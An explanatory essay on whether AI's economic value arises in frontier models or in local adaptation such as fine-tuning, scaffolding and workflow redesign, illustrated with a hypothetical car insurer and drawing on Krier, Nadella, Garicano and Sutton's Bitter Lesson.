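# Where AI's value comes from: central frontier models or local adaptation

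## What the two sides disagree about

People who build, sell and study artificial intelligence disagree about where its economic value comes from. A few well-funded laboratories train general models that can write, read images, program and reason about almost any subject. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. Hardly any organisation uses one without adapting it. In local adaptation, an organisation such as a hospital or law firm supplies its own data and instructions, connects the model to its software, sometimes trains it further, and changes how its staff work.

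One side holds that most of AI's value comes from local adaptation and will continue to. The other expects frontier models, as they improve, to take over that adaptation too, until outsiders have little left to add.

Séb Krier, who leads policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) at Google DeepMind, is a prominent advocate for the local side. In *Seb Krier on AGI*, a Justified Posteriors podcast interview, he speaks for himself and not the company. He objects to the idea of a single genius model that does everything, because running a model costs money, a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and most innovations come from organisations and markets. The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* quotes him and disagrees. It argues that people specialise and trade partly because they cannot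 copy a skill from one head to another, and that AI systems may not have that limit. A system that had mastered contract law could give another system the relevant weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, much as one copies a file.

As of December 2026, a few laboratories, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most capable models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter within the licence, are some months behind. Models now work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps and using other software. In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella (2026), says he thinks models are already capable enough for much everyday office work, and that a better model adds little on many well-defined business tasks. Microsoft sells the tools for adapting models, so he has an interest in the answer.

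### The layers of a working system

A hypothetical regional insurer wants an AI agent to settle car-damage claims, of which it handles 40,000 a year. For example, a driver reverses into a post and sends in photos of the dent. The insurer has to check the policy, price the repair, agree on it with a body shop and pay.

The bottom layer consists of chips and the data centres that house them. The insurer owns none of these, so it rents computing time from a cloud company or, more often, pays for it indirectly through a model provider's price per token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Nothing in this layer is specific to cars or insurance, but it determines how much computation the insurer can afford to use on a dent.

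In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Jensen Huang (2026) divides AI into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and says that economic value is created in applications. Huang runs the chip company Nvidia, and every application needs chips, so this view suits his business. His division is also too coarse for the insurer, because most of this debate is about what happens above the model, where he has only one layer.

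The general model can tell a bumper from a door, notice cracked paint, read the policy and draft a polite letter. It gained these abilities by training on an enormous amount of text and images, and every rival insurer can buy the same ones. But it has no information about the labour rate this insurer agreed with a body shop last month, or about the shop on the ring road that always finds a second fault.

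Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on narrower data or tasks, supplies some of that. The insurer has ten years of closed claims, each starting with photographs and ending with the final bill. A model trained on them may even pick up some tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot fully explain, such as an experienced adjuster's sense that a dent at a certain height means a bent bracket behind it. The insurer could also try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A frontier model would price several thousand old claims, and a small open-weight model would learn to imitate its answers.

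Unilever, the consumer-goods company, has built something similar for its trade claims. Nadella says that Unilever, working with Microsoft, started with a frontier model, built a benchmark (a fixed set of tests for scoring a system), and collected claims data and traces. A trace is the record of what an AI system did on a task, including prompts, calls to other software and human corrections. The team then optimised open-weight models until they roughly matched the frontier model on that benchmark, at a fraction of the cost. Nadella gives no figures, and a benchmark the builders made themselves is weak evidence of how the cheaper models would handle a claim unlike any in it. Still, Unilever needed the frontier model much less once it had used it to find out what good work looked like.

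Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, checks and steps to follow. On its own, the insurer's model can only produce text about a claim, but scaffolding lets it look up the policy, fetch part prices, file an estimate, and stop to ask a person whenever the total passes $3,000. Scaffolding can also handle routing, which sends each task to the cheapest model likely to do it well enough, so that a claim for a scratched door goes to a small model and one for a crushed front end goes to a frontier model.

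The checks around an AI tool matter a good deal. *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026) describes a tool built by Timothy Wieneke, who runs a property-claims company. It produced estimates in about 30 seconds and, by his account, was 90 to 95% accurate on roofs. He also found that he could halve or triple the estimate for the same repair work just by changing the prompt. Detecting damage more accurately would not by itself protect the insurer against that. The insurer needs to control who writes the prompts and compare each estimate with past bills.

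A product turns all this into something people can use and buy, with an app for drivers, a screen for adjusters, a contract and a help line. The application layer consists of the companies and products that build on models to serve particular users, and it is already active in insurance. CLARA Analytics has launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). Encircle, which makes a claims app, produces roughly 1,000 AI-written lists of repair work a day, one of its developers told Jergler. The insurer can buy a product from a company like these or build its own.

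The last layer is the work around the product. An AI can estimate car damage in seconds, but a body shop may find more damage when it takes the car apart. Mark Garrett of the research firm J.D. Power told Jergler that the insurer may then need five or six days to get back to the shop, and may come back with questions. A better model would miss less damage, but the insurer could also shorten the driver's wait without AI by changing its rules to let trusted shops approve extra repairs up to a limit.

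Access is a similar problem. Claims systems can now use photographs of a damaged car to estimate the force of the impact and the likelihood of injury, but Green (2026), in *A $1,200 claim took eight months*, points out that this helps only if the team handling injury claims can see them. Reorganisation can also mean fewer staff. Allianz Partners, the travel-insurance and assistance arm of Allianz, plans to cut as many as 1,800 jobs as it brings in AI, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). The planned cuts reflect what managers expect from AI, and the actual results may differ.

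Whenever one of the insurer's adjusters corrects the agent, the correction goes into a trace. Continual learning would let the agent improve lastingly from its own experience of the work. Without it, the agent repeats the mistake unless somebody uses the corrections to write new instructions or fine-tune the model again.

### Capability, income and speed

Arguments about the value of AI tend to conflate three questions: what makes a system capable, who earns the money, and how fast the effects arrive. The insurer's case shows why these questions need separate answers.

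Suppose that the bare general model settles 50 claims in 100 correctly and the insurer's full system settles 85. Without the model the system would settle none, so we can't simply credit the model with 50 and the insurer's work with 35. The layers' contributions multiply more than they add. It is more useful to change one layer at a time, and the two sides make different predictions about what happens when next year's bare model replaces this year's. If the new model settles 80 claims, most of the gap came from a temporary weakness of models, and the insurer's engineering was a temporary workaround. If it settles 55, most of the gap came from the model's lack of labour rates, shop histories and house rules that no outsider has.

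It is also possible that no single model has the capability. Krier, Nenad Tomašev and other colleagues ask researchers to take seriously a "patchwork AGI", in which general capability first appears in groups of agents with complementary skills, each short of AGI alone. They present it in the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), as a neglected hypothesis that safety research should prepare for, not as a forecast. For the insurer, this would mean that a pricing agent, a fraud agent and a body shop's scheduling agent could together do what none of them could do separately.

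Value creation is the total benefit produced, while value capture is the share that a given company keeps as income. Suppose a claim used to cost the insurer $200 in staff time and now costs $80, a saving of $120. The insurer pays $15 of that to a software vendor, which pays $3 to the laboratory whose model it uses. The laboratory receives 2.5% of the benefit, even though the whole saving depends on its model. The insurer keeps $105 at first, but most of that goes to drivers once its rivals buy the same product and cut their premiums.

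If only one laboratory had a model good enough for the job, it could charge $90 a claim instead of $3, and with the vendor's $12 on top the insurer would still be $18 better off than before. The model's capability and the number of dents are the same in both cases, so the higher price comes from having only one seller. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, asks whether model makers will keep their pricing power or become low-margin suppliers of a commodity, and thinks the signs point to the commodity. Someone could agree with him about pricing and still believe that frontier models do nearly all the work.

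The two sides also disagree about how soon the gains will come. At $120 a claim, the insurer would save $4.8 million a year on 40,000 claims. If it trusts the agent with only 2,000 claims in the first year, while its lawyers and the body shops adjust, it will save $240,000, quite possibly less than the project cost. The economist Michael Spence expects the whole economy to follow a similar J-curve. Firms first spend heavily on infrastructure, cleaning up their data and training people, which holds back productivity, and the gains come later. He argues that the payoff from today's investment depends far more on diffusion, the spread of AI models' use through firms and society, than on development, the making of more capable models.

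Spence could be right about that even if the next bare model settles all the insurer's claims, because a firm that has not changed its procedures gets little from even a perfect agent. For the same reason, slow adoption is poor evidence that the models are weak. A laboratory's revenue can also rise while a great deal of valuable local work earns money for someone else or for no one.

### General-purpose technologies and diffusion theory

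Much of the argument for local adaptation rests on the history of general-purpose technologies. These technologies keep improving for a long time, are used across most of the economy, and lead their users to come up with related inventions of their own. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer, and many economists now add AI.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) uses case studies of past industrial revolutions and statistical analysis to examine why some countries gain more from such technologies than others. He rejects the theory that a country pulls ahead by dominating invention in the fast-growing industries a new technology creates, such as steel, cars or semiconductors, and collecting the monopoly profits. This way of thinking led American policymakers to fear Japan in the 1980s, as Wellisz (2024) recounts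 in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book. Japan was strong in consumer electronics and semiconductors, so it looked set to become the leading economic power, but it never overtook the United States.

Ding's alternative, diffusion theory, is that a general-purpose technology yields modest gains while it stays in the industry that produced it and large gains when it spreads to ordinary work everywhere, which takes decades. That spread requires many people who can adapt the technology to a particular mill or office, so the advantage goes to countries with what Ding calls skill infrastructure: schools and training that widen the pool of engineers, shared standards of good practice, and close ties between research and industry. In his words, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter." But there have been few industrial revolutions, and each has several possible explanations.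 The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who admires the book, credits America's lead over Japan to software that carried computing into every sector, an explanation he says is his own.

Diffusion theory concerns countries, which gain from spreading skill almost regardless of who earns the return. O'Reilly, whose company sells AI training and advice to businesses, applies the theory to firms and finds that it needs amending, because an employee who shares a useful discovery may lose by it. An adjuster at the insurer who finds a way for the agent to do half her job has good reason to keep quiet, unless the insurer rewards her for speaking up.

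Electrification is the most common precedent in this literature, and O'Reilly retells the story from a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. When factories first electrified, their owners replaced the steam engine with one giant motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity barely rose. The gains came decades later, after a new generation had redesigned factories to give each machine its own small motor and arrange the floor around the flow of work. An insurer that puts an AI agent in front of an unchanged six-day approval process is doing what those first factory owners did.

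O'Reilly concludes from the spread of electric motors that most of the activity in AI may involve smaller models spread through the economy. But he also notes that as the motors spread, factories stopped generating their own power and bought it from a central grid, so electricity was produced centrally and used locally. If AI follows the same pattern, a few laboratories could supply nearly all the raw capability while millions of firms decide how to use it, and the precedent favours neither side on the question of capability.

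The comparison is also difficult because AI can help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor one plant at a time, which is a large part of why the change took decades and why ordinary engineers mattered so much. An AI agent can write scaffolding, read ten years of claims files and suggest a better approval rule. If it does these things well, some of the scarce skill in Ding's theory comes with the technology, and steam and electricity become poor guides to the pace of adoption. The insurer would still have to give the agent the files, and somebody would still have to persuade the body shops.

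## The case that value is made in local adaptation

In December 2025 Krier set out five short points, which he called half-baked. The boldest is that most of AI's value, and most of the change it brings, will come from products rather than models. A model supplies raw cognitive power, and a product adapts it to the needs of a particular group of users. His example is code editors, many of which he says are really packaged teams of AI agents.

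His other points, including his objection to the single genius model, are mostly about organisation. He thinks there is still a lot to gain from models, but that the gains depend more on how people organise them. Once many agents work together, it starts to matter what they may say to each other, which behaviour the rules reward and how they settle conflicts. He grants that smarter agents are better. His employer, Google, sells both frontier models and products built on them, so it can earn money whichever side is right.

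*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Krier co-wrote, makes the economic argument more fully. It argues that a frontier model is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. Scaffolding then adds to the differences between agents. It builds the knowledge and reasoning habits of one field into an agent, sometimes weakening its other abilities, so two agents that run on the same model can end up with different skills. In the paper's example, several agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone: one searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue figures, another writes code to analyse the trend, and a coordinating agent hands out the work and assembles the results.

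Economic theory supports part of this. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models workers who differ in their skill at two tasks and in how well they coordinate. If no worker is skilled at both tasks, a well-matched team can outperform any of its members. But the benefit depends on coordination, which is still hard for AI agents. OpenAI researchers cited in the paper ran thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems and reported that agents trained together easily fall into working separately instead of dividing up the labour.

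Krier's argument also has a gap, because a single laboratory could own all the agents in a group. Tomašev and colleagues allow that the agents may all be copies of one base model, and that a single coordinator may direct them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes groups of AGI agents that far outperform their members, and considers both markets and central direction as ways to organise them. Even if Krier is right that organisation matters more than individual genius, outsiders might have no part in the organising.

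### What a firm can own

Nadella gives firms a reason to do the organising themselves. In his essay *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, published on 14 June 2026, he warns that companies in every industry could lose their value to "a few models that eat everything they see". He wants each firm to turn its workflows, knowledge of its field and accumulated judgment into AI systems that improve with use, and to keep control of those systems. The technology writer John Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, reads the essay as a rebuke to Anthropic and OpenAI.

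Nadella had explained how this might work earlier that month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. He says a firm of the future will have both human capital, which is the skill of its people, and "token capital", which is the AI capability it has built for itself. To build token capital, the firm needs some weights of its own and a way to keep improving them, because sending requests to somebody else's model does not create any.

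To set up such a learning loop, the car insurer could write private tests that capture what its best adjusters regard as a good settlement. Nadella thinks tests like these may be the most important intellectual property a firm creates. The insurer would combine them with its old claims to make a practice environment, where a model attempts claims and training reinforces the attempts that score well. It would compare several models there and could switch whenever a better one came along. When the system failed on a real claim, the insurer would add that failure to the tests. Nadella calls this a "hill-climbing machine" and says a firm's tacit knowledge is its protection against competitors.

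He admits that an earlier wave of fine-tuning "kind of didn't work", because firms lacked the tools and a good way to collect the data. As a sign that this has changed, he cites an agent that Microsoft had just demonstrated for Land O'Lakes, an American dairy cooperative. In that demonstration, which was the seller's own and covered one task, a model with 5 billion weights delivered the same outcome as one with 500 billion. Microsoft had also just launched seven models of its own, and Nadella confirmed in the interview that the deepest customisation works only with those. But he also has a stake in the laboratories' success, because Microsoft has a partnership with OpenAI that runs until 2032 and, he says, does well whenever OpenAI does.

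Some of his reasoning is circular. He says a world with only two firms would need only two frontier models, but if there are as many firms as today, each will need token capital. The other side doubts that so many firms will still have something of their own to contribute. The June essay adds a political argument, that society will not tolerate a few models taking all the value. He may be right, but if politics has to stop the models from hollowing out industries, they must be capable of it.

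### How much intelligence a task is worth

Nadella's December essay, *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, bases its argument on cost, and much of that argument would hold even if a frontier model could do every job in the company. Nadella borrows from the economist George Stigler, who worked out in 1961 how much information a buyer should look for. Each additional search for a better price brings a smaller return, so at some point another search costs more than it is likely to save. Searching is most worthwhile where prices vary a lot and the stakes are high. Nadella wants firms to treat intelligence the same way and ask "how much intelligence the task is worth".

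Suppose a frontier model costs the insurer 50 cents more per claim than a small model. If its better judgment saves an average of 10 cents on a scratched door and $40 on a crushed front end, the insurer should use the small model for scratched doors and the frontier model for crushed front ends.

Some decisions do not need a language model. Nadella says that Microsoft and its customers use "decision engines", small classifiers that choose from a fixed list of options within milliseconds, to decide when to call a larger model and how much effort it should use. He thinks models eventually become good enough for well-defined tasks, because a trade claim, for example, does not get more complicated when a new frontier model comes out. A firm might adopt the new model because it does well on the firm's tests, then drop it two days later after finding that a smaller model with better context does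 the job at lower cost. Several models together may also do better than any one of them, as he says of GitHub's Copilot Fusion.

Safety gives Nadella another reason for restraint. An extremely capable model may be more dangerous inside a company than a modest one if it is not aligned, meaning it does not reliably pursue the aims people intend. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella said in October he had been wrong to think alignment would come with scale.

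At the end of the essay, which appears in full in Chinese in 凤凰网's *纳德拉：AI竞争的下半场，赢家不是用AI最多的企业* (2026), Nadella writes that if all the companies in an industry use the same models in the same way, they may all get the same answers. A good model will then give none of them an advantage, but their tests, context and feedback loops still can. He proposes checking whether a firm controls its own system by asking if it could replace any model in it and still keep improving the results it cares about.

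The claim about saturation is weaker than it looks, because it concerns tasks as they exist today. Nadella points out that people designed many workflows around the limits of human time and attention, and he urges firms to rethink them. He expects firms to use more intelligence as it gets cheaper, taking on work that was never worth the cost before, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Nobody knows how much capability this new work will need. Nadella advises firms to start with the most capable model available and look for something cheaper once they understand the problem.

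### When intelligence is not the bottleneck

In May 2026 Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo went further in *Three theses on AI value capture*. Their first two theses are about who earns the money, and the third is that intelligence is not the bottleneck. They argue that a more capable model adds only a little value in most applications, because most organisations struggle more to redesign their workflows, obtain the right data, find someone with the authority to make changes, and overcome resistance. They say replacing a six-month-old model with today's best one makes little difference compared with solving any of these problems. They accept that AI is remarkably good at programming, but consider programming a small part of the economy.

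Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes the same case in *Messy Jobs*, a book with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu that was due out a few weeks after the essay. The thesis also supports the authors' advice that Europe and other middle powers should fund a shared open-weight model a step or two behind the frontier and concentrate on using it well.

The authors' main example is a tax authority that wants AI to flag suspected fraud. A frontier model can go through past files, compare declarations and pick out anomalies. But the authority has to legally justify every adverse decision, and the taxpayer can appeal. Existing models can do much of the analysis, so they expect a real but modest gain from better ones.

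For example, suppose the authority's lawyers can defend 500 decisions a year, and 400 of these survive appeal. A better model might choose stronger cases and raise the number that survive to 450. A simpler procedure that let the same lawyers handle 1,000 cases would raise it to 800, even with the old model.

However, working out the legal grounds for a decision is also intellectual work. If a future model could write justifications that hold up on appeal, the lawyers could handle many more cases without any change in procedure. The apparent organisational bottleneck would then have been partly a shortage of intelligence that today's models cannot supply. Taxpayers would still have the right to appeal, and an official would still have to answer for the decision.

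Garicano and Saa-Requejo also cite American hospitals. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion under the HITECH Act to digitise medical records. More than a decade later, physicians spend about half their day completing those records and about a quarter with patients. They conclude that hospitals had the technology but lacked the knowledge to use it. This is good evidence that buying technology is not enough. But the records systems gave doctors more typing to do, and an AI system that wrote the records itself could remove much of that burden with far less reorganisation.

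Their third piece of evidence is the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found that agents accounted for less than 10% of activity in nearly all business functions. Organisational obstacles would explain this, but so would agents that were not yet reliable enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a related argument that adoption is slow.

### The premises of the argument

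The three arguments overlap enough to reconstruct as one:

1. **Local knowledge.** Doing a job well takes facts and judgment that people have only where they do the job.
2. **Scaffolding.** A model is of little use until somebody connects it to the job with software, checks and suitable procedures.
3. **Cost.** Computing power is scarce, so it pays to use no more capability than a task needs.
4. **Specialisation.** A system fitted to one kind of work does it better than a general system, or equally well for less money.

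If these premises are true, AI needs a great deal of local adaptation. But firms and the application layer will provide it only if they can do so better or more cheaply than the laboratories and their models.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo need the fewest of the four arguments. Their thesis depends on local knowledge and on scaffolding, defined broadly to include legal authority and changed ways of working. It does not depend on cost or specialisation, because the tax authority would still have to defend its decisions even if it could use a frontier model without limit and for free. Nadella's advice to match intelligence to the task depends on cost, and also on specialisation when he recommends tuning small models. His claim about competitive advantage depends mostly on local knowledge, because a rival can buy the same software and tune the same small model. Krier needs all four. He uses cost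 and specialisation to argue against a single genius model, scaffolding to explain why products matter, and local knowledge because a product has to suit its users.

Krier's conclusion is also the hardest to test, because nobody can cleanly separate the value a product adds from the value of the model inside it. Nadella instead asks how much the next improvement in models is worth, as do Garicano and Saa-Requejo, and a firm can measure that. The value depends on the size of the improvement. Six months of progress might do little for a tax authority, while five years of it changes the whole job.

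### Which premises would survive much more capable models

The argument from specialisation depends most on the present limits of models. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* says people specialise not only because they cannot copy skills, but also because learning is slow and costly and they cannot use their brains for law and medicine at the same time. A laboratory can run one copy of a model on law and another on medicine. The financial report that needed four agents is already a weak example, since a single agent can now search, read filings and run code. Tomašev and colleagues also noted that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. As of December 2026, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

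Cost will matter as long as computing power is scarce, but the savings from small models may not pay for much adaptation. Suppose a frontier model charges the insurer 90 cents a claim and a small tuned model 5 cents. Over 40,000 claims, the small model saves $34,000 a year, which might just pay for building and maintaining it. If both prices fall by nine-tenths, it saves $3,400, which would not. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that custom models may still be slightly cheaper if frontier prices fall a lot, but they leave out the cost of making them. Their case is stronger if lower prices increase use, as in the Jevons paradox. If the insurer starts running a hundred checks on each claim instead of one, the saving at the lower prices rises to $340,000.

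Local knowledge is more durable, because a model cannot deduce a privately agreed labour rate, however intelligent it is. A commenter on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* defends Krier on these grounds, arguing that any AI, no matter how powerful, will work better with context for the specific job. That seems right, but the work of supplying that context could shrink. Today an engineer may spend months preparing ten years of an insurer's claims files for AI. A more capable agent might need only permission to read them. The insurer's knowledge would then be as necessary as before, but the business of preparing it would disappear.

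Scaffolding will probably survive only in part, since better models are likely to write their own code for connecting to a claims system. In Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krier argues that other obstacles, such as regulation, court cases, old computer systems and cultural adjustment, are structural, and that more capable models will not simply remove them. When 95% of a process is automatic, he notes, the remaining 5% can determine how fast the whole process runs. He says AI might find ways around such obstacles, as Indian drug companies did in the 1990s when they invented much cheaper manufacturing processes, but that even this took years of trial and negotiation with regulators. He expects the economy's capacity to absorb AI to remain an important constraint for some time, "although not forever".

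Legal authority is the part of local adaptation that depends least on a model's capability. A model that assesses taxes better than any official still has no power to issue an assessment. A legislature could give it that power, though, and would have more reason to after the model had been accurate for several years.

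## The case that general models absorb the layers built on them

Someone can accept all four premises and still doubt that local adaptation will remain a separate business, because AI might do the adapting. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, the reply to Krier on the forum LessWrong, makes the most sweeping version of this case. It answers points Krier made in December 2025, so it was written then or later. A drafting note under the essay links to shorter posts by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who has written about AI alignment research on the forum, so he is probably the author.

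The author thinks economists treat AGI as a tool that people will use, when it would be an agent able to do whatever people do. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Jan Kulveit similarly criticizes economists who write about the world after AGI for changing the numbers but keeping the structure of the economy much as it is. He grants that this approach mostly worked for earlier technologies.

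### Making products as a task for AI

Krier argues that products turn a model's raw power into something useful. The LessWrong author replies that making good products and scaffolding is "itself a task that can be learned", and that people learn it every day.

A vendor's staff build the insurer's claims agent by watching adjusters at work, writing the scaffolding, testing it on old claims and fixing whatever fails. People of ordinary talent learn to do this within a few years, so AGI could do it too, almost by definition. The insurer would then ask a general agent to settle car claims, and the agent would write whatever software it needed.

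That argument is convincing for that kind of AI, but it doesn't show how much today's models, or next year's, can do. Writing the code is probably the easiest part to hand over to a model. Finding out what adjusters really do requires access to them, and some of them have reason to keep quiet.

An agent that did all of this would still be doing local adaptation, so Krier could be right about where the value arises even if the application layer shrinks to almost nothing.

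### The Bitter Lesson

According to *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, somebody announces every few months that a specialised AI has beaten the frontier models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, thanks to clever design or carefully chosen data. A few months later, the paper says, the next general model overtakes the specialised one while also improving at everything else. The paper cites no specific cases and relies instead on a well-known essay about the history of AI.

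*The Bitter Lesson* (Rich Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in what human experts know the obvious way to improve a system. But within slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead.

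Chess is his first example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Go followed the same course 20 years later, and its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but modern neural networks have replaced those programs.

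Sutton sees one pattern in all four fields. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems, which they find satisfying and which always helps in the short term. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders it. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of using more computation for search and learning.

Some kinds of scaffolding can lose their value as general models improve. If the insurer's vendor writes 300 rules to help a model distinguish dents from shadows, a later model will probably make them useless. The rules might still be worth writing. If they cost $100,000 and save $30,000 a month for a year, the insurer gains $260,000.

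The lesson less clearly favours a single general model. The chess machine that beat Kasparov combined a general method with special hardware and software, and it only played chess. An insurer that fine-tunes a small model on ten years of closed claims is also using learning, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. The LessWrong conclusion depends on the further claim that a model trained on everything will beat many models that each learn from less. Sutton's examples do not show that, and the LessWrong author, in a footnote, names Go as an exception to the rule that frontier models do everything best.

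The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded a week later in *A Better Lesson*, where he interpreted Sutton as arguing for computing power and learning over built-in knowledge. That dispute is about how to design AI systems. A product also has a contract, a price and a help line, and the history of chess programs has little bearing on those.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are enough like search and learning for the lesson to hold. In each of Sutton's examples, it is fairly easy to check an answer. A game has a winner, and a researcher can compare a transcript with the words somebody spoke. But the insurer may not find out for a year whether a settlement was fair, and its adjusters may disagree even then.

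Sutton ends by saying that he wants AI agents that "can discover like we can", rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. Both sides could cite this remark. Frontier models learn a great deal from text in which people recorded their discoveries, so an advocate of local adaptation could say that the next discoveries will come from agents at work, such as one that learns which shops find a second fault. An advocate of general models could answer that an agent able to learn this for itself needs no vendor to teach it, and that the same agent could learn it at every insurer. Sutton's remark is about how agents should learn and doesn't settle who should own what they discover.

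### One mind in place of many

The LessWrong author claims that AI models fall into roughly a single ranking. A model that is better at one task tends to be better at the others, and frontier models are the best at nearly all of them. The author attributes this partly to laboratories training their models on the whole internet and soon copying each other's innovations. A general model can also take in new workflows, tools and business contexts through fine-tuning, instructions or simply more computation. The author therefore concludes that a laboratory should put as much computing power and data as it can into one giant model.

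The author offers no measurements for any of this, and the drafting note lists the passage among those to improve. The claim is about quality, but Krier's objection was partly about cost. The author twice quotes his remark that running costs are finite but never answers it.

The theoretical part of the essay proposes thinking of AGI as "universal intelligence", which can absorb the skills of any other intelligence, and points to two idealised mathematical models. Solomonoff induction predicts data by considering every computer program that could have produced it, giving more weight to shorter programs. AIXI adds a rule for choosing actions. No real computer could run either in full, but a smaller version shows why merging minds looks possible.

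Suppose 1,024 specialists each assign a probability to a long sequence of events, and a combined predictor averages their probabilities. If specialist *i* gives the sequence probability P*ᵢ*, the combined predictor gives it at least P*ᵢ*/1,024, because the average includes that specialist's share. Predictors are usually scored by their surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The combined predictor's surprise is therefore at most log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, more than the best specialist's. Those 10 bits cover the whole sequence, however long it is, so the average penalty per event becomes tiny as the sequence grows. One predictor can therefore be almost as good as each specialist at that specialist's own subject.

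But this predictor has to run all 1,024 specialists, which brings back the problem of cost. A laboratory hopes instead to fit their skills into one network, but the mathematics does not guarantee that this will work. The combined predictor also has no information that the specialists lacked.

The author moves from universal intelligence to a radical view of markets. On this view, people use prices because information about what others want and can make is scattered and hidden. They use contracts because they cannot verify each other's promises, and property rights because two people often cannot use the same thing at once. A unified AI that could inspect all of its own parts would need none of these internally. The author asks why AGIs "would remain separate enough to need trade".

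If the same frontier model worked for both the insurer and a body shop, and the two copies negotiated next year's labour rate, they might be able to share everything they know in a second. But the insurer does not want the shop to learn the highest rate the insurer would accept, so it would insist on keeping the copies separate. The case against trade is much stronger inside a single organisation, where the copies serve the same owner.

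Some commenters raise related doubts. One notes that economists mostly expect people to trade with AIs, which remains possible as long as people have something to offer. For example, an AI can order a burrito but may have no robot to make one. Another asks how AI agents would come to trust each other, since an agent that had learned to cheat would cheat other agents too.

### The model as the product

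Alexander Doria made an older, commercial version of the argument in *The model is the product* (2025), predicting that laboratories would move into the application layer and displace the companies there. Doria trains open models, so he was not promoting his own business.

In a Hacker News discussion of the article, a reader summarised its argument in three steps, and Doria called the summary "wholly correct". First, new training methods and cheaper computation let models do more of an application's work. Second, the laboratories respond by building their own products and refusing outsiders access to the models inside them. Third, the application companies have little left to sell, and their investors lose out.

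He is referring to reinforcement learning, the training on scored attempts that Nadella recommends to firms. In a conventional AI product, a programmer decides that the system should first search, then read, then summarise. Training on the whole task lets the model make those decisions, including which tools to use. Doria's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that browses the web and writes reports. He says OpenAI did not make it by wrapping software around its existing model, o3.

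A laboratory could treat claims software in the same way. Once a vendor has shown that insurers will pay for an agent that reads photographs, checks policies and drafts settlements, the laboratory can build thousands of simulated claims, train a model on them until it can do the whole sequence unaided, and sell the result. Doria sums up the vendor's choice as "training or being trained on". In his view, companies that build on someone else's model give the laboratory free market research and training data. Even if a contract forbids the laboratory to train on a vendor's data, the laboratory would probably still learn that insurers buy claims software.

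Doria expects laboratories to specialise their models and restrict access to them, whereas the LessWrong author expects one model trained on everything to make specialised models pointless. The claims vendor loses in both forecasts, but if Doria is right, specialisation is still valuable and the laboratories do it themselves.

His account of the laboratories' motive is weaker. He calculated that the available chips could supply everyone on Earth with 10,000 tokens a day from a frontier model. He saw far less demand than that and concluded that selling tokens no longer worked as a business. One Hacker News commenter replied that a single recent request had used 26,098 tokens of input, more than two and a half times that daily amount. Another compared AI to chips and solar panels, where prices keep falling but companies that can keep expanding production still do well. Falling prices do not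 force laboratories to sell applications, though they may want to anyway.

A co-creator of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, disagreed with the conclusion but admitted to being biased. The commenter said that, by Doria's logic, every online software company is just a "compute wrapper", doomed because Amazon's and Google's clouds could see its data and do the same things. The commenter argued that a language model is more like an engine, that somebody still has to build a safe and comfortable car around it for thousands of kinds of user, and that the car maker can change engines. Doria replied that the engine comparison had been fair until recently, but that models were now "taking the driver seat".

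The comparison with cloud companies fails if Doria is right about training. Amazon does not learn to write payroll software by running a payroll company's servers, but a model trained on simulated claims does learn to settle them. Switching models protects the vendor only while someone is willing to sell it a good one. Someone probably will be, because several laboratories compete and open-weight models are only some months behind.

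Data may be a better defence. Doria agreed that established companies could keep agents away from their data, and said he already saw some doing so. He thought this would only slow the laboratories, which could buy some of the data and use simulations to reduce their need for the rest. A model may learn how to negotiate from a simulated body shop, but it will not learn which real shop pads its bills. Another commenter argued that if the shortage of data limits how far a laboratory can specialise a model, anyone else with the same data can specialise one just as far.

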